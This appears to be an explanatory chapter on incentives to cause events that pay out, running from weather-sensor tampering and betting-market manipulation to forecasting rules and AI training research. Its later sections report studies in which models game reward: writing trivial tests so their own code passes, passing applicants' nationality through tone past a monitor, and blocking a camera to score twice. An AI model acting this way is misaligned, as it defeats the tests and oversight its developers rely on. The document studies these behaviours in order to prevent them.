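If somebody did heat the sensor, they raised the reading without warming the evening, and the bets still paid out because they were on the reading. Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport on April 19, so the bets still depend on a single instrument. If they used the middle value from several stations, a cheat would have to tamper with more than one. This would also protect pilots and air traffic controllers, who have no money at stake but rely on the same readings.

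### Rain gauges in Colorado

The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, one of the people who reported the odd readings, was watching the station because his company certifies *parametric insurance* there. This kind of policy pays when a measurement reaches an agreed level, without requiring proof of a loss. The United States government funds similar cover for farmers, which pays when less rain falls than usual. Such cover avoids one kind of moral hazard because farmers can't collect more by neglecting their crops. The insurer also doesn't have to investigate each field. But farmers may be able to trigger a payment by tampering with the rain gauge, even though they can't stop the rain.

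Two farmers from Springfield, Colorado, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, took advantage of this. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they and others tampered with and damaged rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 so that the gauges recorded too little rain. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that a disgruntled farmhand had the job of tampering with some of them. Unlike the Paris case, this one ended in guilty pleas. FreshFruitPortal's *Colorado farmers face prison time, $6.5M settlement in insurance fraud case* lists penalties of $3.1 million in restitution, $3.5 million to settle civil claims, and prison terms of two months for Esch and six for Jagers.

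Requiring an insurable interest would not have prevented this fraud, because a farmer with real fields has a stake in the rain. The cover does not limit the payment to the actual loss, which is the insurer's other protection, so a farmer whose fields got plenty of rain could collect for a drought that existed only in the records.

### Moving the price that settles a bet

A trader who bets on a price can often change it legitimately, or at least openly, by buying or selling. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to raise its price to the starting level or higher.

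Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, model such manipulation in three steps. First, somebody buys the contract, and nobody else can tell whether the buyer is a manipulator or an ordinary trader. Next, one trade in Bitcoin moves its price up or down. Just before the close, there is a final chance to trade, which goes to the manipulator if she holds the contract. If the price has already risen, she does nothing, because she expects to be paid anyway. If it has fallen, she buys Bitcoin to push it back up.

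The dealers who quote Bitcoin prices know that a late purchase may come from a manipulator who has no information about Bitcoin's value. The more often they expect manipulation, the less they raise the price after a late purchase, which limits how often manipulation is worthwhile. This also harms ordinary buyers of the contract, because the dealers raise the price less after honest late purchases too. In the paper's numerical example, a contract that costs 0.50 pays an ordinary buyer with probability 0.47.

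Earlier research on prediction markets was more reassuring, and some of it found that manipulators can make prices more accurate. That research mostly concerned people who distort the market's forecast of an event they don't control, which lets better-informed traders profit by correcting the forecast. A trader who pushes Bitcoin's price across the bet's threshold changes the event itself, so someone who correctly predicted what the price would have been otherwise loses the bet.

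Dai and colleagues compared Polymarket's public record of every trade with trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the five-minute contract launched, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even, which is when moving the price is most likely to change the result. In these close periods, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

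They then labelled the 10% of periods with the most unusual bursts of late trading as manipulated. In those periods, 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million over two months, while small traders lost $7.6 million. The labels need some caution because genuine news could also cause a burst of trading and overturn a bet. The researchers also selected the 821 accounts for having profited in those periods. Still, the reversals and the timing of the launch make news a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

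The best evidence comes from August 2026, when Polymarket changed the rule to use an average price instead of the price at a single moment. From August 14, the average covered the last 60 seconds. The table shows how often the favorite lost when the odds had given it at least a 90% chance.

| Period | Large late push towards the less likely side | Periods without a large push |
|---|---|---|
| February 12 to April 8 | 34% | 1% |
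| May 20 to August 6 | 27.1% | 0.7% |
| August 14 to October 31, with averaging | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Over the 79 days before the change, a group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, but they made only $8,000 over the 79 days after it. Any group chosen for its past profits is likely to do worse later, but that would not explain why the pushes also stopped deciding bets.

Averaging works because it makes pushing the price more expensive. To raise a 60-second average by 0.03% using only the last ten seconds, a trader has to raise the price by 0.18%. In the barn example, with a payment of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of a natural fire, starting a fire isn't worthwhile if it costs more than 9. The payer doesn't have to find out who lit it. But the protection depends on the size of the bets, since a large enough payment would justify pushing the price for longer.

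A longer contract also helps. Over fifteen minutes, the price usually has time to move far enough from its starting point that a small push at the end rarely decides the bet. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled in the same way, raised late order flow on Binance by only about 7%, and Dai and colleagues detected no effect on prices.

### Defaults arranged to trigger a payment

A *credit default swap* is a contract that pays the buyer if a named company fails to meet its debts. The buyer may have lent the company money and want protection, or may simply be betting. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, wrote that the market depends on the premise that companies "seek to avoid defaults" (CFTC 2018).

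In late 2017, the American homebuilder Hovnanian agreed to default on a small amount of debt in a deal that gave it financing from GSO, a lender owned by Blackstone. The default would trigger payments on credit default swaps (*Isda seeks consensus on CDS clean-up*). IFR's *CFTC steps into debate on voluntary defaults* adds that Hovnanian owed the missed payment to its own subsidiary and was in no immediate danger of default when it made the deal.

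This is much like paying a neighbour to burn a barn, except that the company defaults on its own debt and misses only a small payment to a subsidiary. The missed payment costs the company very little, while the swaps may pay a great deal, so both sides of the deal can gain at the expense of whoever sold the swaps. Solus, another investment firm, sued GSO over the arrangement but dropped the case after a settlement in May 2018, according to The Real Deal's *Blackstone, Solus settle Hovnanian credit default swap dispute* (2018), so the lawsuit didn't produce a ruling on whether such a deal is allowed.

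The industry found it hard to write a rule against these defaults. Robert Pickel, a former head of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) and an expert witness in Solus's case, said people wanted to ban them but asked, "How do you properly define them?" Lawyers quoted by IFR suggested raising the minimum size of default that triggers a payment, or requiring that the company's finances have worsened.

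ISDA chose the second approach. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes ISDA's proposed "credit deterioration requirement", under which a missed payment counts only if it results from, or results in, a worsening of the company's creditworthiness or finances. ISDA also proposed a list of considerations for deciding whether a default meets the test. It published the final version on July 15, 2019, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

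The requirement applies only to contracts that include it. It doesn't depend on who arranged the default, so the seller doesn't have to prove a secret agreement, but it leaves two gaps. A declining company could still time its default to suit a swap holder. And because a default also counts if it *results in* a deterioration, a deal that seriously damages the company may pass the test while a harmless one fails. The swap holder would have to offer the company more to agree to a damaging deal, so the rule makes arranged defaults more expensive, much as averaging raises the cost of manipulating Bitcoin bets.

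Regulators also worried about other methods besides arranged defaults. vLex's *CFTC Scrutiny Of Opportunistic CDS Strategies Extends Beyond Manufactured Credit Events* reports that the CFTC had seen 14 uses of opportunistic strategies in the swap market over about two and a half years.

### Why scoring rules reward certainty

Paying for accurate forecasts may seem safer than paying for a particular event, because the forecaster starts with no reason to prefer one outcome over another. A *scoring rule* sets the payment according to the probability the forecaster stated and what then happened. The rule is *proper* if forecasters who can't affect the event expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe.

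A common example is the quadratic rule. If the forecaster says that the barn will burn with probability p, it receives 10 × (1 − (1 − p)²) after a fire and 10 × (1 − p²) otherwise. Suppose the true chance is 0.1. A forecast of 0.1 earns 1.9 if there is a fire and 9.9 if there isn't, so the forecaster expects 0.19 + 8.91 = 9.1. A forecast of 0.3 averages 8.7, and a forecast of 0 averages 9.

Honest forecasters earn more when the event is easier to predict. On average they get 7.5 for an event with a chance of 0.5, 9.1 when the chance is 0.1 or 0.9, and the full 10 when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who can act therefore has a reason to make the outcome certain. With the barn's usual costs, forecasting 1 and starting a fire yields 10 − 1 = 9, while forecasting 0 and preventing a fire yields 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Waiting yields 9.1, so the forecaster prevents a fire. But if the natural chance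 of fire were 0.5 and nobody could prevent it, waiting would yield only 7.5, so the forecaster would burn the barn to get 9.

Some forecasters can affect the event merely by publishing a forecast. Suppose depositors read a forecast of a run on their bank, and the more likely it says a run is, the more of them withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, let the chance of a run be 0.2 + 0.6 × p. The quadratic rule then gives these results:

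| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 |

Only a forecast of 0.5 is accurate once people have read it, but it earns the least because it makes a run hardest to predict. The forecaster earns more by announcing that a run is certain or that it is impossible, though either announcement is wrong one time in five. The rule still penalises the error, but in this case the forecaster gains more from making the event more predictable.

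### Traders who also decide the outcome

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies the same problem with two traders. Alice and Bob trade and then each cast a vote of 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. Each has some private information about which vote is right. The market price starts at 0.5, and a scoring rule pays each trader for improving on the previous price. Under a quadratic rule, the payment is how much the trader reduces the squared error.

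Alice trades first. If she raises the price, she will vote 1 whatever Bob does, because a higher average vote earns her more. Bob may then trade too, and his two sensible choices are to raise the price to 1 and vote 1, or to return it to 0.5 and vote 0.

Without discussing it with Bob, Alice can leave him enough of the profit that he gains nothing by voting against her. If she raises the price to 0.75 and both vote 1, the contract pays 1. Her trade cuts the squared error from 0.25 to 0.0625, so she earns 0.1875, and Bob earns the remaining 0.0625 by moving the price to 1. If Bob votes 0 instead, the contract pays 0.5, and he earns the same 0.0625 by moving the price back to 0.5. Alice stops at 0.75 because a higher price would make Bob prefer to oppose her. At 0.9, for example, he would earn only 0.01 by agreeing with her but 0.16 by opposing her.

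In the model, Bob votes honestly if he does not trade. If the chance that he trades is low enough, Alice honestly forecasts the average vote. In one of the paper's examples, Alice believes there is a 75% chance that Bob's information favours a vote of 1. She abandons the profit-sharing price only if the chance that Bob trades is below about 5%.

When both trade, the final price always matches the outcome, so the market's record would look perfect even though Bob's vote no longer depends on what he knows. A record of accurate forecasts is poor evidence of honest forecasting when the forecasters can decide the result. However, the model gives the two traders equal power, and Chakraborty and Das exclude cases like large elections, where one person has very little effect.

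### Scoring rules that allow for influence

Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it influences what it predicts. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their forecasts. It also constructs rules for yes-or-no questions that, in the paper's model, don't reward this manipulation.

In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after publication, like the forecast of 0.5 for the bank. In their simulations, the highest-scoring forecasts are often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. They also prove that, for a yes-or-no question and a forecast with limited influence, one can choose a scoring rule that makes the highest-scoring forecast as close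 to a fixed point as desired.

In the bank example, let D(p) be how much more the forecaster receives if there is a run than if there isn't, after forecasting p. The gain from making a run more likely depends on D(p), while the penalty for a wrong forecast depends on D′(p), the rate at which D(p) changes with p. If a small increase in the forecast raises the chance of a run by 0.6 times as much, the forecast with the highest expected reward is off by 0.6 × D(p)/D′(p). An exponential rule, with D(p) proportional to e^(20p), makes D(p)/D′(p) equal to 1/20 everywhere. The forecaster then says 0.575 when the actual chance is 0.545, an error of 0.03.

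The payments that achieve this accuracy give the forecaster a stake in the event about 22,000 times as large after a forecast of 0.575 as after one of 0.075. If the payer can afford the larger stake, the smaller one gives the forecaster almost no incentive to be careful. D(p) is also always positive, so the forecaster always earns more if there is a run. It would gain by spreading a rumour about the bank, even though it no longer gains much by publishing a false forecast.

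Accuracy may not be enough either. Suppose depositors panic if they read that a run is likely and stay calm if they read that it isn't, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate. Under the exponential rule, the forecaster earns more by forecasting 0.9 and so making a run likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when an event has more than two possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee forecasts close to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after it has influenced the event. Roughly, a yes-or-no forecast can only be too high or too low, and one rule can penalise both errors steeply. With three outcomes, a forecaster can also shift probability between two of them to make the third more likely, and no rule can penalise errors steeply enough in every direction at once.

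### Forecasts for each option, and rival forecasters

Often a forecast affects the event only because somebody uses it to make a decision. The decision-maker can then ask for a separate forecast for each option, so that the forecaster doesn't have to account for how the forecasts will affect the choice, but this creates a new way to cheat.

Suppose a company can pursue one of two projects, with success chances of 0.5 and 0.1, and will choose the one with the higher forecast. It pays the forecaster by the quadratic rule for whichever project it pursues. Honest forecasts lead it to the first project and give the forecaster an expected payment of 7.5. If the forecaster instead says that the first project has no chance, the company pursues the second, and the expected payment rises to 9.1. Nobody discovers the lie, because the false forecast kept the company from trying the first project.

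*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) solves this problem by giving every option some chance of selection and paying more for forecasts about unlikely options when they are chosen. If the company pursues its less favoured project one time in 20 and multiplies the payment by 20 when it does, the lower chance and the higher payment cancel out. With a matching adjustment for the favoured project, each forecast counts equally, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. But the company must actually carry out the less favoured project one time in 20. That may be tolerable for an advertising campaign but would be hard to defend for a medical treatment or a war. Cutting the frequency to one in 1,000 would require multiplying the payment by 1,000.

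Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the random choice by using rival forecasters, each rewarded with its own score minus the other's. Choosing an easily predicted project raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. If one forecaster says the first project has no chance and the other honestly says 0.5, the company can pursue it based on the second forecast. The liar then expects a score of 5 and the honest forecaster 7.5, so after subtraction the liar expects to lose 2.5 and the honest forecaster expects to gain 2.5. Hudson proves that under this scheme the decision-maker can identify and take the option it prefers.

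The two payments always add up to zero, so the rivals can't profit together by agreeing on a lie. But an outsider who wants the second project could still bribe them. The correction also depends on what the rival knows. If the honest forecaster didn't know about the first project's good prospects, it couldn't offer a better forecast.

### Paying only for forecasts that nobody reads

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* proposed rewarding an AI system only for answers that are randomly chosen to stay hidden. This stops the system from gaining by a forecast's effect on readers. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.3 when nobody reads a forecast. The system then does best by always answering 0.3, because it earns a reward only when its answer is hidden.

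The answer is a forecast of what happens if nobody reads it, so it may be inaccurate once someone does. If depositors read a forecast of 0.3, the chance of a run in the earlier example becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. But this kind of forecast can be exactly what a barn owner needs. An owner who reads that the barn will probably burn can clear away the straw, and the warning is useful even if the fire never comes.

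Some of the hidden answers will be warnings that somebody needed. The system must also be unable to influence which answers stay hidden, so their selection has to be an *unriggable event*, one whose expected probability is the same whatever the system does. And when the system answers a question, it must pursue only the reward for that question. Otherwise it could use an answer published today to make next month's events more predictable, and get a higher reward when some of next month's answers stay hidden.

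Even if all of this works, it only stops the forecast itself from influencing the outcome. A forecaster who can reach the thermometer gains just as much by heating it to match a hidden forecast as a published one.

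## Control incentives and intention in causal diagrams

A forecaster whose pay depends on the thermometer's reading has a reason to heat the thermometer if they can reach it. Everitt and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a test that a designer can apply before the agent acts, using only a diagram of what causes what. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that people can analyse a system's incentives without fully understanding its internal workings.

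### A diagram of the fire

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some of its nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximise), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent knows the fact when it decides.

The barn needs five nodes. A is the agent's action, F is the fire, and W is whatever starts fires by itself, such as faulty wiring. The two utilities are P, the payment, and C, the cost of the action. Arrows run from A and W to F, because both affect whether there is a fire, and from A to C. The payment rule determines which arrows lead into P:

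| Rule | Arrows into the payment |
|---|---|
| Pay on the event | F → P |
| Pay unless caused | F → P and W → P |
| Pay on the baseline | W → P |

W has an arrow to P under the last two rules because both rules use F(b), the fire that would have happened if the agent had waited, and F(b) depends only on W.

### What a control incentive is

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* (or "control incentive") on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to more reward. One can check for this by imagining that the agent could choose its effect on the variable separately from everything else its action does. If that choice would change its expected reward, the agent has the incentive.

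In symbols, let a be the action that an optimal policy picks, and let X(d) be the value X would have had if the agent had picked d instead. U(a, X(d)) is the agent's utility when it takes action a but X has the value X(d). There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U(a, X(d))] ≠ E[U(a, X(a))].

Both averages take as given whatever the agent knows when it decides. The right-hand side is just the reward the agent actually expects.

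Under pay on the event, the best action is to start a fire, which yields 9. If the agent takes that action at the same cost of 1, but we give the fire the value it would have had if the agent had waited, the average payment falls to 1 and the total to 0. Because the total changes, the agent has a control incentive on the fire. Under pay on the baseline, the best action is to wait, which yields 1 whatever we do to the fire, so the agent has no control incentive on it.

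Under "pay unless caused", the best action is again to wait, which earns 1. If we give the fire the value it would have had under arson, the barn always burns, but the agent is paid only when the barn would have burned anyway, so the total is still 1. If we give the fire the value it would have had under prevention, the total drops to 0, so there is a control incentive. The agent gains nothing by lighting the barn, but it loses money by preventing a fire that would otherwise have happened.

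### The path test

These calculations used the probabilities and costs, but Everitt and colleagues proved that the arrows alone can rule an incentive out. A control incentive on X is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to a utility. The first half of the path gives the agent an opportunity to influence X, and the second half gives it a motive.

The path is necessary because the two averages are equal without it. If no arrows lead from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing X(a) with X(d) changes nothing. If no arrows lead from X to a utility, the replacement may change X but can't change the reward.

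To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram that has such a path and construct a world in which the incentive exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, every variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The utility then equals the agent's choice, so the best choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have after a choice of 0, the utility would be 0.

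So a path makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the agent can start fires but can't prevent them. Pay unless caused still has the path from A through F to P, but the only loss we found came from prevention, so the agent no longer has a control incentive on the fire. Similarly, under exact indemnity, an owner who loses 10 in a fire receives 10 from the insurer, so the path through the fire to the loss and the path through the fire to the payment cancel out. The path test would flag both arrangements, and a designer would have to calculate the payoffs to see that they are harmless.

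Everitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The test can't compare the strength of two incentives, so it treats a reward of 10 the same as a reward of 0.01. The designer also has to know the causal structure, and diagrams of this kind can't easily represent a structure that changes over time.

Another limit is that the agent's abilities might change. Under pay on the baseline, the agent would gain from worse wiring, since F(b) would be 1 more often. It has no control incentive on the wiring, because no arrow runs from A to W. But the wiring does have *value of control*, an older term that Everitt and colleagues use for a variable the agent would gain from setting if it could. If the agent finds a way into the fuse box before the season starts, the diagram gains an arrow from A to W, and the agent then has a control incentive on the wiring.

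### Two places to cut

A designer who wants to remove a control incentive can cut the path on either side of X.

Locking the barn or moving the sensor out of reach cuts the agent's influence on X. The reward doesn't change, but an agent that can't reach the fire can't put it out. Another option is to cut X's influence on the reward, as basing the reward on the baseline does for the fire. The agent can then still fight fires, but the reward gives it no reason to.

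Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks, uses the second kind of cut. To see what this can achieve, suppose a site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves after declining one. The user accepts each cat post with probability 0.5. They accept a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them enthusiastic about pandas, and they then accept every later panda post.

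| Posts suggested | Actual clicks expected | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender rewarded for actual clicks suggests pandas, and the redesigned one suggests cats. But the redesigned system's diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the user's opinions. If every available post is inflammatory, the user's opinions will change no matter which ones the system picks.

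### Foreseen but not intended

The control incentive describes what any optimal agent in a given situation would gain. A payer who wants to exclude deliberate losses instead needs to know why a particular agent did what it did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) answer that question with the same kind of diagram in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. As an informal test, they ask whether Bob would have been just as happy with another action guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

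Suppose the garage is worthless to Bob, is insured for 10, and would never burn by itself. Lighting it costs him 1, so burning it yields 9 and waiting yields 0. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, waiting would yield 10 and he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. He also intended the fire, as a means, because if it were guaranteed he would get the money without having to light it. If only the destruction of Alice's car were guaranteed, waiting would still yield 0 and he would still light the fire, so he foresaw the loss of the car but did not intend it.

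Now suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 2 to him. Burning the garage is then worth 11. Waiting would be worth 10 if the money were guaranteed, 2 if the loss of the car were guaranteed, and 12 if both were. Only guaranteeing both makes waiting better than burning the garage, so under the definition Bob intended both outcomes. He intends the loss of the car whenever it is worth more than 1 to him, because that loss alone then outweighs the cost of the fire.

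The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′ that it could have followed. Let Y be a set of outcomes. The agent intended them if

E[U(π)] ≤ E[U(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)]

and if no smaller set would do. The requirement of a smallest set keeps Alice's car out when Bob cares only about the money. Ward and colleagues also require the smallest set of circumstances in which to fix the outcomes, so that an agent doesn't get credit for intending what would have happened regardless. This has an awkward consequence for a payer. If the only alternative is to wait, an arsonist who strikes on the night of a lightning strike did not intentionally cause that fire. The but-for test excuses him for the same reason.

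The definition does handle agents that let a fire happen. Suppose an agent walks past smouldering straw when preventing a fire would take effort worth 0.5 and no payment is on offer. If prevention took no effort, it would be just as good as walking on, so saving effort was the agent's whole reason and it didn't intend the fire. Now suppose a payment of 10 is on offer. Even if prevention took no effort, it would be worse than walking on, because the agent would lose the payment. To make the two equally good, we would also have to guarantee that the fire happens whichever the agent chooses. The fire is therefore part of the agent's reason for walking on, so the agent intended it.

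Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed an earlier definition in 2018 that starts with variables and then covers particular outcomes. As Ward and colleagues restate it, an agent intends to *influence* a variable if some alternative policy would be at least as good as the chosen one if that variable, perhaps together with others, were guaranteed to turn out as it does under the chosen policy. The agent intends to *bring about* a particular value if it intends to influence the variable, the value can occur under its policy, and no other value that can occur would be better for the agent.

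Ward and colleagues object to the last condition. They describe a video recommender that profits most when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it can't influence whether this happens. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" while asleep, but not the watching it actually causes with addictive videos. Their own definition avoids this result. They prove that under it, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision was an actual cause, in the Halpern-Pearl sense, according to the agent's own model of the world. Someone driving to murder his uncle who unknowingly runs him over on the way has not killed him intentionally.

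They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, the same path that a control incentive requires.

### Testing for intention

A researcher can put the same program in the same situation twice, with one fact changed, and see whether it acts differently. An insurer can't do this with Bob, giving him the money and watching whether he still burns the garage, to find out whether he wanted it. Ward and colleagues use this kind of test in a behavioural version of their definition, under which an agent intended an outcome if fixing that outcome in advance changes what the agent does. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its situation and departs from an alternative only for a strictly higher reward.

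The researchers applied the behavioural test to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, this change showed that it had intended the user to get help. In another trial, the researchers instructed the model to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit, stopped if the user mentioned a banana first, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

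The test gave a doubtful result in one case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this means that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than establish that the user would know how to make C-4 whatever the model did.

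These are single demonstrations, and the researchers themselves judged whether a reply had changed meaningfully. Later evidence suggests that a language model's behaviour may not track incentives as the theory assumes. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models 240 times on 60 tasks with checkable answers and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A system that gave the models more resources for some tasks raised success on the hardest group from 0.60 to 1.00. A null result from 240 runs doesn't exclude a small effect, and the study measured success rather than intention. Still, promising a reward in a prompt may not create the causal link that an experimenter would represent with an arrow in the diagram.

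### When something else carries the same information

Removing X from the reward can fail if another variable that still affects the reward changes with X. Suppose a mobile game chooses each new player's first opponent and is rewarded for what the player then spends. A longsword costs 5 and an equally good mace costs 10. A player who loses to an opponent with a mace comes to believe the mace is better and buys one.

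The designers want the game to stop exploiting this. They reward it for the purchase it predicts the player would make with their *original* ranking of the weapons, everything else being equal. The path through the player's changed ranking is gone. But players also learn how to use whatever weapon they see, so the game's records contain only two kinds of case:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking afterwards | Skill the player learned | Purchase |
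|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Equal | Longsword | Longsword, 5 |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace | Mace, 10 |

Predicting the reward for choosing the mace requires predicting what a player would buy who had learned to use a mace but still ranked the weapons equally. The records contain no such player, and two models fit them perfectly. In the first, the ranking determines the purchase. This model predicts a longsword, so the game gains nothing by choosing the mace. The second model, in which skill determines the purchase, predicts a mace, and the game keeps matching new players with mace-wielding opponents.

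More data would help only up to a point. A few players might lose to a mace without changing their ranking, but the game would then base its predictions for everyone on these unusual players, who perhaps buy weapons for their looks. The redesign works better when the variables are independent. If the expensive weapon were a flashier sword, players would learn the same skill from either opponent, and only the ranking could explain the difference in purchases.

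Everitt and colleagues' definition expressly ignores side effects, so an agent without a control incentive on X may still affect X. They point out that every optimal policy might affect X in the same way even if X has no influence on the reward. The full name includes the word "instrumental" because the criterion identifies only the variables that an agent could use as a means to its reward. Later work on the same theory adds a separate concept, the *impact incentive*, for variables that an agent will affect whether intentionally or not.

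That answers the objection as far as the theorem goes, but it doesn't help the player who buys the mace. The player's skill still lies on a path from the choice of opponent to the reward, so the path test would flag it if the designers had thought to include it in the diagram. They could then cut that path too, but each cut makes the game worse at its job, and a designer who kept cutting would end up with a game that chooses opponents at random.

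The same problem affects any payer who has to estimate F(b). Suppose the insurer's model uses what is stored in each barn to estimate whether it would have burned anyway, and in past records barns with petrol burned more often. An agent paid on the baseline has no reason to light a fire, but it has a reason to bring in petrol.

### Cutting off later steps

Suppose the agent can commit arson in two steps, by carrying petrol into the barn on Monday and lighting it on Tuesday, when it would collect a reward of 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so Tuesday's reward also reinforces carrying in the petrol on Monday.

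Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that breaks this connection, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*). Each action receives only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The approval score for Monday's action then depends on what the owner thinks of putting petrol in a hay barn. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer.

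The MONA paper uses the path test to prove which control incentives MONA removes. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state of the world, that state affects the one after it, and every state affects a reward the agent is trying to maximise. The agent therefore has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the utility for the current action excludes later rewards, so no path to that utility runs through them. The agent keeps a control incentive only on the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer. MONA also doesn't remove the motive to light petrol that is already in the barn, because lighting it takes one step and is rewarded immediately.

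Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where cheating takes several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on proper tests that the researchers had held back.

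In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set the correct answers to match nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored above that limit and received almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

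The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the round when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original study's published data and adds a pilot in which a trained model, instead of a perfect overseer, provided the approval.

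| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath attributes the last result to too little training, and his runs were short, at most 3,072 steps compared with roughly a million in the original. His agents mostly failed to do anything useful, so their clean record is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

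The approval must not depend on what happens later. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The cheating came back, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. In the diagram, this approval restored a path from the summary through the later decision to the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval is based on that expert's prospects. But even when MONA works, it can miss good plans that look like mistakes, because an overseer can't approve of them. The paper's example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, and MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not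 recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought it better to watch for cheating and correct it.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

The path test and the theorem about MONA describe agents that follow optimal policies. But training produces systems that earned reward in the past, and these systems may fall short of the optimum or pursue something other than reward.

Ward and colleagues discuss an example from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers later put it directly in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. The reward gave the agent a control incentive on getting the coin, but by the behavioural test the agent didn't intend to get it. An agent trained with coins in many places did pursue them.

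The opposite mismatch worries a payer more, since an agent may keep causing an event after the payer has removed every reason to. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with an established "character" might cheat in ways its training doesn't reward. In one loan experiment, they got a sign wrong and accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still avoided the subject and passed the information on through tone, probably because earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality.

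Removing the incentive can still undo a habit if training continues long enough. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended task in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch.

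## Path-specific objectives

MONA removes an agent's incentive to pursue anything beyond its next step. That is a large sacrifice if the designer is worried about only one thing, such as a fire or a user's opinions. A narrower method lets the agent plan any number of steps ahead but excludes any reward its actions earn by changing that one thing.

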